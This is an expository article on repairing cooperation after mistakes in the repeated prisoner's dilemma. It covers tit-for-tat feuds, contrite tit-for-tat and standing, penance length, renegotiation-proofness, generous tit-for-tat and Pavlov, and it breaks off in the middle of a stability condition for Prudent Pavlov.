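# Repairing cooperation after mistakes: contrition, apology and credible signals

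## How one mistake turns into a run of retaliation

People, firms and states often cooperate with no authority to make them do so. Each side helps because the other helps, and each expects the other to stop if it cheats. Economists and biologists call this reciprocity. The threat of retaliation discourages cheating, but accidents can also trigger retaliation. When a parcel goes astray or a message reads as an insult, the injured side responds as if the other had acted in bad faith. The other side meant no harm, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Researchers study ways to end such quarrels, including accepting punishment, forgiving, apologising and paying compensation. Game theorists have worked on the problem since the 1980s with mathematical models and computer tournaments, and psychologists and economists have run experiments with volunteers. The same questions now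 arise for AI agents that deal with one another.

### The game

Most of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use the customary payoffs. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points (R, the reward). If both defect, each earns 1 (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator earns 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), so two players who both defect for this reason earn 1 point each when they could have had 3.

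Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. Theorists usually also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other; here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other.

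Many experiments use a simpler version, the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains a larger amount b. If the player defects, neither payoff changes. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so the ratio b/c alone measures how much cooperation is worth.

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in either game if it is played once, but repetition provides one. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or eight when w is 7/8, and each can reward or punish what the other did before. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It was the simplest entry in the computer tournaments that made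 it famous, and it won. Robert Axelrod, who organised the tournaments, states in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000) that a player facing tit-for-tat can do no better than play it too when w is at least (T − R)/(T − P) and at least (T − R)/(R − S). The first bound makes permanent defection unprofitable, and the second makes it unprofitable to defect every other round. With T, R, P and S equal to 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bounds are 1/2 and 2/3, so a two-in-three chance of meeting again is enough.

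### One slip, many rounds

That result assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects (slip) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
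| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 4 Ben copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Ben's cooperation. In round 5 they swap roles, and they keep swapping until another accident interrupts them. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, though neither has ever wanted to defect except in reply. Boerlijst and colleagues call this a vendetta, and Axelrod calls it the echo effect. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar give an example from international politics in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*. Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard after it strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, and Cold War tension then rose sharply for a short time.

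A second accident can end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. In a round when Ann is due to defect and Ben to cooperate, if Ann cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and the feud ends. If Ben defects by mistake, both defect, and each then copies the other's defection for 1 point a round until another slip brings back the alternating feud. Over a very long game, the pair therefore moves among mutual cooperation, alternating feud and mutual defection. A slip by either player ends any of these spells, so all three last equally long on average. Every second spell is an alternating feud, and each spell in between is equally likely to be mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in the feud and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player averages (T + R + P + S)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the figure that Boerlijst and colleagues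 derive for the game that never ends.

The error rate does not appear in that formula because rarer errors both start and end fewer feuds. This is why tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise (random error), as Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*.

Mistakes do more damage in tit-for-tat as the game goes on. Each move copies the opponent's previous one, so it traces back through a chain of copies to one player's opening move, and a mistake can flip any copy in the chain. If one move in a hundred misfires, the chance p that a given player cooperates in round t is (1 + 0.98ᵗ)/2. The two players' moves in a given round trace back to different openings, so they are independent, and the expected payoff is 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)². That gives about 2.92 points in round 8, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round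 100. Partners can almost ignore the problem if they expect to meet only eight times, but not if they deal with each other for years.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can invade. For this to hold, any newcomer must earn less against the residents than they earn against each other. If those payoffs are equal, the newcomer must earn less against its own kind than a resident earns against it. Boerlijst and colleagues find that tit-for-tat fails this test for every value of w when every move carries a small risk of error.

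Ben's choice in round 4 shows the reason. If he retaliates, he earns 5 now and 0 in the next round, and the cycle repeats. If he lets the matter drop, he earns 3 in both. Letting it drop is better whenever w is above 2/3, the same bound above which tit-for-tat can deter exploiters. So whenever the threat of retaliation is strong enough to deter exploiters, the injured player does better by not carrying it out. Axelrod's theorem still holds for players who never make mistakes, since they never reach round 4 of the table.

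### Whose error, and who can tell

Two kinds of error can start a run of retaliation. In an implementation error, a player does the opposite of what it intended, and both sides see the act correctly. Van Lange and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes the wrong exit and arrives late for an appointment, where both people know the driver was late. In a perception error, the player acts as intended, but one side misreads the act. For example, a colleague answers an e-mail promptly, but a spam filter blocks the reply, and the person waiting for it concludes that the colleague didn't bother to answer. Au and Nau (2006) point out in *Is it Accidental or Intentional* that only an implementation error changes the outcome of the round.

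The difference matters for repair because it determines whether the two sides agree on who defected first. After Ann's slip in round 3, both know that she did. If Ann instead cooperated in round 3 but misread Ben's cooperation as a defection, she retaliates in round 4, he answers in round 5, and the moves alternate just as before, but each is sure that the other started it. A remedy that depends on the guilty party making amends then fails, because neither player believes they are guilty.

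Even after a simple implementation error, Ben can see what Ann did but not what she meant to do. In an experiment by Rand and Fudenberg, chance altered some of the players' moves, but each player could see what the other had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to intentions. It seems that losing points to an accident does little harm to a partnership if the victim knows it was an accident.

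People who don't know whether a bad outcome was an accident have to guess. Van Lange and colleagues had volunteers decide how many coins to give a partner whose replies followed a fixed program. When accidents sometimes reduced the gifts and the partner strictly matched what it received, the volunteers cooperated less. The researchers explain this with older findings in psychology that people tend to attribute a bad outcome to the other person's character and overlook the circumstances.

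Players who know that errors happen can also learn to tolerate some defections. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 people for repeated donation games with w = 7/8. In the main treatments, a computer reversed one intended move in eight. It told players when it had reversed their own move but never when it had reversed their partner's. Where the benefits were large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, players kept cooperating in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. At the highest benefit, where b was four times c, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when one move in sixteen was reversed, and only 59% when one in eight was. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the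 experiment in 2016.

### Why saying sorry may not be enough

If the problem is that Ben cannot see what Ann intended, Ann could tell him. Au and Nau borrow a famous example from the trenches of the First World War, where British and German infantry had been keeping an informal peace. A German salvo landed during a quiet spell. It did no damage, but both sides took cover and the British began to swear. Then a German soldier climbed onto his parapet and shouted that his side was very sorry, hoped no one was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the apology worked because the German infantry had consistently behaved as if they wanted the peace to last.

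Ann may have no such record, and a player who had defected on purpose would tell Ben the same thing. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and binds nobody. Such a message can still help two players whose interests agree, but the receiver has little reason to believe it when a liar would also gain by sending it.

A costly signal avoids this difficulty. It is believable because sending it would not be worthwhile for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. The German's words carried no risk, but he spoke them in plain view of armed men who had just come under fire, and the risk he took may have persuaded the British as much as the record did.

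Money can serve the same purpose. Axelrod discusses a study of bonds whose running example is a law firm that is about to spend heavily on training a new lawyer and wants assurance that the lawyer will stay. A bond that the lawyer forfeits by leaving makes leaving less attractive and reduces the firm's loss if the lawyer leaves anyway. The firm also learns something from the lawyer's response to the offer, since a person who plans to leave has more reason to refuse it.

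### The dilemma of repair

The injured side can forgive too little or too much. The strategy Axelrod calls Grim Trigger is at the unforgiving extreme. It cooperates until the other player first defects, then never cooperates again. It came 52nd of 62 entries in his second tournament, and last among the 39 that never defected first. Errors make it do worse, because a single mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is far milder, since it goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does, but it still gets stuck in cycles of retaliation.

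At the other extreme, a player who forgives every defection gives a constant defector 5 points a round and gets none. Noise also lets exploiters pass off deliberate defections as mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues note that someone who claims to have been too busy or too sick to help may be lying. In the one treatment of their experiment where constant defection was the only equilibrium (b was 1.5 times c), it was also the most common strategy and earned the most.

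A player who forgives too little therefore keeps the quarrel going, and one who forgives too much pays exploiters. The general analysis of tournaments in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* confirms that when players cannot monitor each other perfectly, being cooperative and being hard to exploit pull sharply apart. Molander's result is more hopeful: a limited amount of unconditional generosity repairs most of the damage without inviting exploitation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare three remedies of this kind: generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections pass; contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts retaliation for its own slips; and Pavlov, which changes its move after a poor payoff. All three work through moves alone. Apologies and payments give the players more to choose from, and after a defection the decisions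 come in roughly this order:

1. Whose error was it, if it was an error at all?
2. Should the player at fault accept punishment without hitting back?
3. Should the injured player forgive, and how often?
4. What should the player at fault offer: words, money or a promise?
5. What price should the injured player ask, so that someone who plans to defect again would rather not pay it?
6. How can the injured player check the result, beginning with whether the one who apologised cooperates in the next round?

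## Accepting punishment for your own mistake

The feud between Ann and Ben continues because Ann copies Ben's retaliation. If she accepted it and cooperated in round 5, both would earn 3 points a round again. Tit-for-tat doesn't let her do that, because it responds only to the other player's last move, and Ben's retaliation is the same move as an unprovoked defection. To tell the two apart, the players need a record of who had cause to defect.

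### Standing

The economist Robert Sugden proposed such a record in his book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). Each player has a label, good or bad, which Sugden calls standing, and both begin the game with a good one. After every round the players update the labels. Boerlijst and colleagues use these rules:

- A player who cooperates comes out in good standing, whatever happened before.
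- A player who defects stays in good standing if, going into the round, they were in good standing and the other player was in bad standing.
- A player who defects in any other situation comes out in bad standing.

A player using contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless they are in good standing and the other player is not. Here is what happens when both players use it and Ann defects by mistake in round 3.

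| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's standing afterwards | Ben's standing afterwards | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | defects (slip) | cooperates | bad | good | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | good | good | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | good | good | 3 | 3 |

Ben's defection in round 4 is justified, so he keeps his good standing, and Ann regains hers by cooperating. Each earns 5 points over rounds 3 and 4 instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. The accident lowers each player's total by one point, whereas the tit-for-tat feud lowers it by half a point for every round it lasts.

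Ben loses more than Ann if the game might end before round 4, because he may never get his turn. With a continuation probability of 7/8, Ann's slip makes her lose 0.625 points on average, while Ben loses 1.25. According to *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text on repeated games from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Sugden saw round 4 as both punishment and reparation, and conceded that the reparation is only partial. In a donation game, the victim of a slip loses b and gets back only the smaller amount c a round later.

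### Why following the rule pays

Suppose Ben uses contrite tit-for-tat. Ann's best move depends on the standings, and there are three situations to check.

When the two have the same standing, Ben cooperates. Ann can cooperate as well and earn R now and R in the next round. Or she can defect on purpose, earn T, and then repent by taking S while Ben punishes her. After those two rounds the pair is in the same position either way, so Ann does better to cooperate when

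R + wR > T + wS.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this condition becomes 3 + 3w > 5, or w above 2/3. Boerlijst and colleagues mention a related strategy, Remorseful Prober, which occasionally defects and then accepts retaliation without defecting in return. Over the two rounds, such a probe earns 5 points whatever the value of w, while cooperating earns 5.7 if w is 0.9 and 4.5 if w is 0.5.

When Ann is in bad standing and Ben in good, Ben defects whatever she does. If she accepts this and cooperates, she gets S now and R next round. If she resists, she gets P now, and since she is still in bad standing she faces the same choice again. Accepting at once beats resisting for a round and then accepting when

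S + wR > P + wS,

which is 3w > 1, or w above 1/3. Resisting saves her a point today and costs her three tomorrow.

When Ann is in good standing and Ben is not, Ben cooperates, and both will be in good standing afterwards whatever Ann does. She earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so she should retaliate whatever the value of w. Retaliating was a mistake for the injured player under tit-for-tat, but it is the better choice here because Ben won't retaliate in return.

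A standard result in the theory of repeated games is that if a player can't gain by departing from a strategy once, in any situation, they can't gain by departing from it repeatedly. So when w is above 2/3, these checks cover every strategy Ann might try, including constant defection.

Boerlijst and colleagues state that contrite tit-for-tat is always evolutionarily stable. This is compatible with the figure of 2/3 because "always" covers all the payoffs they consider, but not all values of w. They say they are mostly interested in values of w close to 1, and they assume that 2R exceeds T + S. As w approaches 1, the condition against deliberate defection becomes 2R > T + S and the condition for accepting punishment becomes R > P, so both hold in every prisoner's dilemma they consider. The claim fails when relationships are too short. At a temptation of 5.5, one of the values in their simulations,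 w must exceed 0.83, or about six rounds on average.

The result also depends on mistakes. FAO, citing the game theorist Ken Binmore, reports that without them Sugden's strategy is not strictly stable, because a player who always cooperates earns just as much against it and can spread. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that a small chance of error solves this problem. An unconditional cooperator then does worse, because after a contrite partner slips it earns 3 points in the next round when it could have taken 5. Errors eventually produce every possible history, so a fixed strategy can be stable if it is the best response to itself after each one. Boyd showed that a modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but constant defection does too, so stability alone cannot explain how contrition would arise.

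### How much penance

The one-round penance is a convention, and Sugden also considered longer ones. Under his variants T2 and T3, an offender must cooperate for two or three rounds before regaining good standing. He saw that the penance must be heavy enough to deter deliberate defection, but not so heavy that the offender gives up on good standing and keeps defecting, which is especially likely when the game may end soon. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a rule that anyone who defects during the penance must start it again, the two limits are as follows.

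| Rounds of penance | Deliberate defection does not pay if w is above | Offender accepts the penance if w is above | Victim's net result from one slip, w close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | loses 1 point |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 | gains 1 point |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | gains 3 points |

A strategy must meet both limits, so the larger one applies. Two rounds of penance support cooperation in slightly shorter relationships than one round does, and three rounds need a longer relationship than either. Two rounds also more than make up the victim's loss, so Ben would come out ahead whenever Ann slipped and would have a motive to report slips that never happened.

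### Contrition against other strategies

Contrite players can get started among people who always defect if there are enough of them. Sugden worked this out, ignoring errors, for strategies he called brave reciprocity, which cooperate first, keep cooperating with one another, and stop after one round with a constant defector. In a donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.98, these strategies earn more than constant defectors once they make up about 2% of the population. Contrite tit-for-tat does as well here as tit-for-tat because it loses to a constant defector only in the opening round. Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, does much worse because a constant defector exploits it every second round.

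Boerlijst and colleagues also propose a stricter relative of the contrite rule, called Remorse. A Remorse player cooperates if they are in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. If Ann slips in round 3, she takes her punishment in round 4 as before. In round 5 both are in good standing, but they did not both cooperate in round 4, so both defect. That puts both in bad standing, so both cooperate in round 6. Each player loses 3 points because of the accident, three times as many as under contrite tit-for-tat.

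Remorse is stable when T + wP exceeds R + wR, meaning that the injured player does better by defecting for 5 points and then accepting a round of mutual defection than by overlooking the mistake and earning 3 points twice. Pavlov is stable when the inequality is reversed. Remorse is therefore stable when the temptation T is large, and Pavlov when it is small. Contrite tit-for-tat is stable in both cases if w is high enough.

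To see which of these strategies a population would reach, the same researchers simulated evolution. Each strategy consisted of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of moves and standings. Every intended move misfired with probability 0.001, and payoffs were long-run averages over an endless game. Strategies that earned more than the population's average grew in share, and those that fell below 0.1% of the population died out. In each of a million or more time steps, a new random strategy had a 1% chance of entering at a share of 0.11%. The researchers ran 100 simulations at each of two values of the temptation payoff, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, always starting from a population of constant defectors.

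| Where the run ended | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of strategies close to contrite tit-for-tat | 68 | 63 |
| Pure contrite tit-for-tat | 11 | 8 |
| Remorse or a mixture close to it | 21 | none |
| Pavlov or a mixture close to it | none | 20 |
| Weakling or a mixture close to it | none | 9 |

Weakling cooperates only when it is in bad standing. Two Weaklings alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, averaging 2 points a round. Everywhere else the population ended up cooperating and averaged close to 3 points a round. In a version where players take turns, all runs settled on strategies close to contrite tit-for-tat.

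Contrite populations were the most common outcome by a wide margin, but this doesn't make contrition the stronger competitor. When a contrite player meets a Remorse player, both earn about 2.86 points a round at T = 5.5, while each earns 3 against its own kind, so whichever strategy becomes common first wins. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute contrition's lead to the larger number of strategies that behave almost exactly like it, which makes a random search more likely to land near it. They also gave every strategy access to correct standings from the start. They found that the contrite rule breaks down when players misread each other's moves.

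### Doing without a shared record

Each label takes up very little memory, and Boerlijst and colleagues show that remembering a fixed number of past moves, however large, can't replace the labels. Suppose that for a long time Ann alone has defected in every odd round and Ben alone in every even round. If Ann started the feud, her defections are unprovoked and his are justified, so the contrite rule requires Ben to defect after an odd round. If Ben started it, her defections are justified, so he should cooperate after an odd round. If Ben remembers only the last hundred rounds and the feud is older than that, his memories are the same in both cases, and he can't tell which move is right.

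In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) avoid public labels by making each player responsible only for their own errors. A player uses tit-for-tat until they notice they have defected by mistake, and then for a while does the opposite of what the other player last did. If Ann defects by mistake against Ben, both defect in the next round. Ann then cooperates while Ben defects, and after that both cooperate. The repair takes one round longer than under the contrite rule, and each player loses 3 points.

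A player who remembers three rounds can repair cooperation faster. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search all of the roughly 18 quintillion fixed strategies that react to the last three rounds. They looked for strategies that meet two criteria that usually conflict. Two players who both use the strategy must cooperate practically all the time as errors become rare, and a player who uses it must never earn less in the long run than the opponent, whatever the opponent does. About 7 trillion strategies meet both criteria. Some 4.3 trillion of these also earn strictly more than an unconditional cooperator when matched with one, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and letting defectors invade.

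The 4.3 trillion strategies recover from a slip in 839 different ways. The most common, which 21% of them share, is also the shortest, and it is the contrite pattern: the offender cooperates while the victim defects once, and then both cooperate. From this group Murase and Baek picked one they could describe in words, CAPRI, named after the initials of its rules:

1. *Cooperate* if both players have cooperated for the last three rounds.
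2. *Accept* punishment if you defected by mistake from mutual cooperation. Cooperate while the other player punishes you, and go on cooperating afterwards.
3. *Punish* the other player with a single defection if they defected from mutual cooperation, then return to cooperating.
4. *Recover* cooperation if either of you cooperates during a spell of mutual defection.
5. *Defect* in every other case.

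After Ann's slip, she cooperates under the second rule and Ben defects once under the third. By following these rules, they then return to mutual cooperation.

Two rounds of memory would not be enough for this. Suppose Ben defects, Ann punishes him, and he immediately defects again. In the last two rounds, Ann defected and then cooperated, while Ben cooperated and then defected. Those rounds would look the same if Ann had defected by mistake and Ben had punished her. If Ann were contrite and remembered only two rounds, she would therefore accept Ben's second defection as deserved punishment, and he could repeat this forever. In the cycle that Murase and Baek describe, Ben defects twice for each of Ann's defections. With a third round of memory, Ann can tell that Ben defected first, and she defects under the fifth rule.

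Two CAPRI players return to cooperation after any single error, so they stop cooperating only when two errors come close together. One accidental cooperation is enough to get them out of mutual defection. If errors happen one time in a thousand, leaving mutual defection is roughly a thousand times more likely than leaving cooperation. As errors become rarer, the share of time spent defecting shrinks towards zero.

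A player can't gain by abandoning CAPRI against a partner who uses it. Murase and Baek's *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2021) proves this in a few lines. The player who switches can't earn more than the partner, and their combined payoff can't average more than 2R a round, so that player earns at most R, the same as with CAPRI. The paper also extends the strategy to groups of any size by having players count defections since the last round of full cooperation. Those who have defected most cooperate, and the others defect until the counts are equal. For n players, this needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds.

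These proofs assume an endless game in which later rounds count as much as early ones. CAPRI is also less contrite than its second rule suggests. If Ann defects by mistake and her partner doesn't punish her, she cooperates once, reaches a situation that none of the first four rules covers, and then defects until another error occurs. She restores cooperation only if her partner punishes her. Against most other strategies CAPRI behaves like Grim Trigger, so it restores cooperation mainly when both players use it.

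When Murase and Baek included CAPRI among the available strategies in their 2020 simulations, it came to dominate under a wide range of conditions. Such strategies evolve less readily when new strategies are drawn at random, as they were in Murase and Baek's *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023). In a fully mixed population, strategies that never lose and still cooperate with themselves made up only about one in a thousand players. These strategies became dominant when the population consisted of small groups whose members played only with each other and occasionally copied outsiders.

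### Why the victim does not call off the punishment

Ann's penance has another advantage over harsher threats when the players can talk. Under Grim Trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. If w is 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points to each player from any round onwards, and permanent mutual defection is worth 10. A deliberate defection would bring Ann only 5 points now and 9 later, so the threat should deter her. But if she defects anyway, she and Ben would each gain 20 points by agreeing to forget about it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players would carry out this punishment. If players believe that cooperation can last, one past defection gives them no reason to abandon it. And if Ann expects Ben to overlook the offence, the threat no longer deters her.

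Grim Trigger is subgame perfect, the usual standard for a credible plan, meaning that neither player would ever gain by departing from it alone, even after someone has broken it. Farrell and Maskin add a condition for players who can reconsider the plan together. A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the futures it can lead to is worse for both players than another of those futures. Grim Trigger fails this condition because both players prefer 30 points to 10.

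Contrite tit-for-tat passes when w is above 2/3. At w = 0.9, after Ann's slip, her future is worth 27 points and Ben's is worth 32. If she proposes skipping the punishment, Ben refuses because his total would fall from 32 to 30. Remorse fails because both players would prefer to skip the round of mutual defection that follows the penance. CAPRI also fails because, after some histories, its fifth rule keeps both players defecting until one of them slips.

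In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, van Damme (1986) proved that if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than mutual defection does, even when they can renegotiate. This disproved Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only constant defection would survive renegotiation, which a reviewer of the version published in 1989 called "spectacularly wrong". Under van Damme's penance, the player who punishes always profits from doing so, so the proof doesn't need the usual threat to punish anyone who fails to punish.

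Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledge the correction and add that in this game cooperation can be sustained for exactly the same values of w whether or not the players can renegotiate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim Trigger deters defection when w is at least 1/2. At w = 1/2, one round of penance is too mild, since it leaves the offender with a future worth 3 points when deterrence requires at most 2. Two rounds leave 1.5, and the offender would rather go on defecting, which is worth 2. A penance of random length solves the problem. After each round, the players toss a coin that both can see to decide whether to stop or do another round. The offender's future is then worth exactly 2, which is just low enough to deter the offence and just high enough to make the penance acceptable.

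Penance lowers the pair's total payoff. Ann and Ben earn 5 points between them when she cooperates and he defects, but would earn 6 if both cooperated. No other choice of moves could make both better off in that round, because Ben already earns the most the game allows. Both could gain, though, if they cooperated and Ann paid Ben directly.

The method also needs a way of hurting the offender that doesn't hurt the victim. Farrell and Maskin's general theorem requires a pair of moves that gives the victim at least their normal payoff and keeps the offender below the offender's own normal payoff, even if the offender cheats during the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, penance does this, since Ben earns 5 instead of his normal 3, and Ann can get at most 1. It is harder for two firms that keep prices high by agreement, because a firm under punishment can always undercut its rival's price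 slightly and take the market. Farrell and Maskin calculate that such an agreement survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least 32% of the joint profit. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors where both players get nothing when they choose the same move, the offender can always earn at least as much as the punisher, so no penance is possible and the players gain no more from repeating the game than from playing it once.

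## Forgiving the other side, and what to do when accounts differ

Contrite tit-for-tat works only while Ann and Ben agree about who made a mistake. Each player keeps their own record of who is in good standing. If one of them misreads a move (a perception error), the two records no longer match.

Suppose both players use the contrite rule, and in round 3 Ben cooperates but Ann sees a defection.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's record afterwards | Ben's record afterwards | Ann's points | Ben's points |
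|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates (Ann sees a defection) | Ben bad | both good | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | both good | Ann bad | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | Ben bad | both good | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | both good | Ann bad | 5 | 0 |

In round 4 Ann punishes Ben for an offence he never committed. Ben has cooperated throughout, so he sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it in round 5. Ann believes her punishment settled the matter, so she sees a new offence, and the pattern repeats. From round 4 on, each player averages (T + S)/2, or 2.5 points a round, as in a tit-for-tat feud. Boerlijst and colleagues work through this case and find that two Remorse players do even worse after a misread move, averaging (T + S + 2P)/4, or 1.75 points.

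Both players always follow the rule, and only another error can end the feud, such as Ann misreading one of Ben's defections as cooperation. A remedy for misreadings has to work without settling who started the feud.

### Forgiving some defections at random

A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability g. The player doesn't ask who was to blame, so it makes no difference whether a slip or a misreading started the feud. The feud ends the first time either side forgives.

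More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but makes exploitation more profitable. The best value of g is therefore the largest one at which defecting still doesn't pay. Suppose Ben is generous and the relationship is long, with w close to 1. If Ann defects once and then goes back to cooperating, she gains T − R now. In the next round Ben retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs her R − S. The single defection doesn't pay if

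T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S).

If Ann defects in every round, Ben forgives her a share g of the time, and she averages gT + (1 − g)P. That doesn't pay if it is no more than R. Solving both conditions for g gives the highest safe level of forgiveness:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so Ben can forgive one defection in three. A player who always defects then averages 2.33 points a round against him, and one who defects every second round averages exactly 3, the same as a cooperator.

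Generous players lose slightly more points after a slip than contrite players do. After Ann's slip, Ben retaliates with probability 2/3, Ann answers his retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on, so a slip leads to two retaliations on average. Each defection against a cooperator lowers the pair's total by one point, so the slip and the retaliations together lose them three points, compared with two under the contrite rule. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, two players who forgive a third of defections average 2.97 points each per round in a long game. Two who forgive only a tenth average 2.91, still far above the 2.25 of tit-for-tat.

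Shorter relationships leave less room for forgiveness, because the game may end before Ben retaliates. The condition for deterring a single defection becomes T − R ≤ w(1 − g)(R − S). At w = 0.9 Ben can forgive at most about 26% of defections, and at w = 2/3 he can't forgive any.

In a donation game both terms of the formula equal 1 − c/b. A theorem by Boerlijst and colleagues about endlessly repeated games implies that if Ben forgives exactly that share of defections, Ann averages b − c a round whatever she does. She therefore has no reason to prefer cooperating to defecting. To give her a reason to cooperate, Ben must forgive slightly less often.

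Generosity lowers a player's score when the other side does not intend to cooperate. Against a constant defector, Ben averages 0.67 points a round instead of the 1 he would get by always defecting. Boerlijst and colleagues note that generous players do very poorly in a population of defectors and can thrive only after another strategy has established enough cooperation.

### Pavlov and its more cautious relative

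Pavlov, which cooperates only after a round in which both players made the same move, can recover from a misreading. Suppose both players use it and Ann again misreads Ben's cooperation in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates (Ann sees a defection) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
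| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |

Ann thinks the moves in round 3 differed, so she defects in round 4. The moves in round 4 really do differ, so both players defect in round 5. The moves now match, so both cooperate from round 6 on. The remaining rounds would have been the same if Ann had seen round 3 correctly but defected by mistake in round 4. Pavlov corrects both misperceptions and mistaken moves because each player responds to the latest pair of moves, and the players soon agree again on what those were. Neither has to decide who was at fault.

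Only Ben loses from this, however. Over rounds 4 and 5, Ann earns 6 points, the same as she would have earned by cooperating, while Ben earns 1. Ann might therefore defect on purpose. Deliberate defection leaves her worse off if R + wR exceeds T + wP, the stability condition from the previous section. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this becomes 3 + 3w > 5 + w, which requires w to be above 1, so Pavlov is never stable. If T were 4, Pavlov would be stable for any w above 1/2. In a donation game the condition is w > c/(b − c), so when b is four times c, Pavlov is stable if the chance of meeting again is above one in three.

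A constant defector exploits a Pavlov player every second round and averages 3 points a round, the same as each player earns when both cooperate. The Pavlov player averages half a point. Pavlov players also exploit unconditional cooperators: after one accidental defection, a Pavlov player keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round until another error occurs. This keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population.

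Pavlov also combines badly with contrition. Suppose Ann is contrite and Ben uses Pavlov. After Ann defects by mistake, she cooperates while Ben defects, and she considers the matter settled. But Ben's move differed from hers and earned him 5, so he defects again. Ann now has cause to retaliate, and they enter a three-round loop in which each averages 2 points a round: Ben alone defects, then both defect, then Ann alone defects. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that over an endless game each player averages about 2.33, although either would earn nearly 3 with a partner who used the same rule.

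The same paper proposes Prudent Pavlov, which fixes some of these weaknesses by punishing for longer. After any defection, a player using it cooperates again only after two rounds of mutual defection. The player keeps count by marking their own defections with one of two tags, and doesn't need to track the other player's standing. If Ann misreads Ben's move in round 3, she alone defects in round 4, both defect in rounds 5 and 6, and both cooperate in round 7. A slip leads to the same sequence.

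The longer punishment makes deliberate defection less attractive. Prudent Pavlov is stable when

R + wR + w²R > T + wP + w²P.

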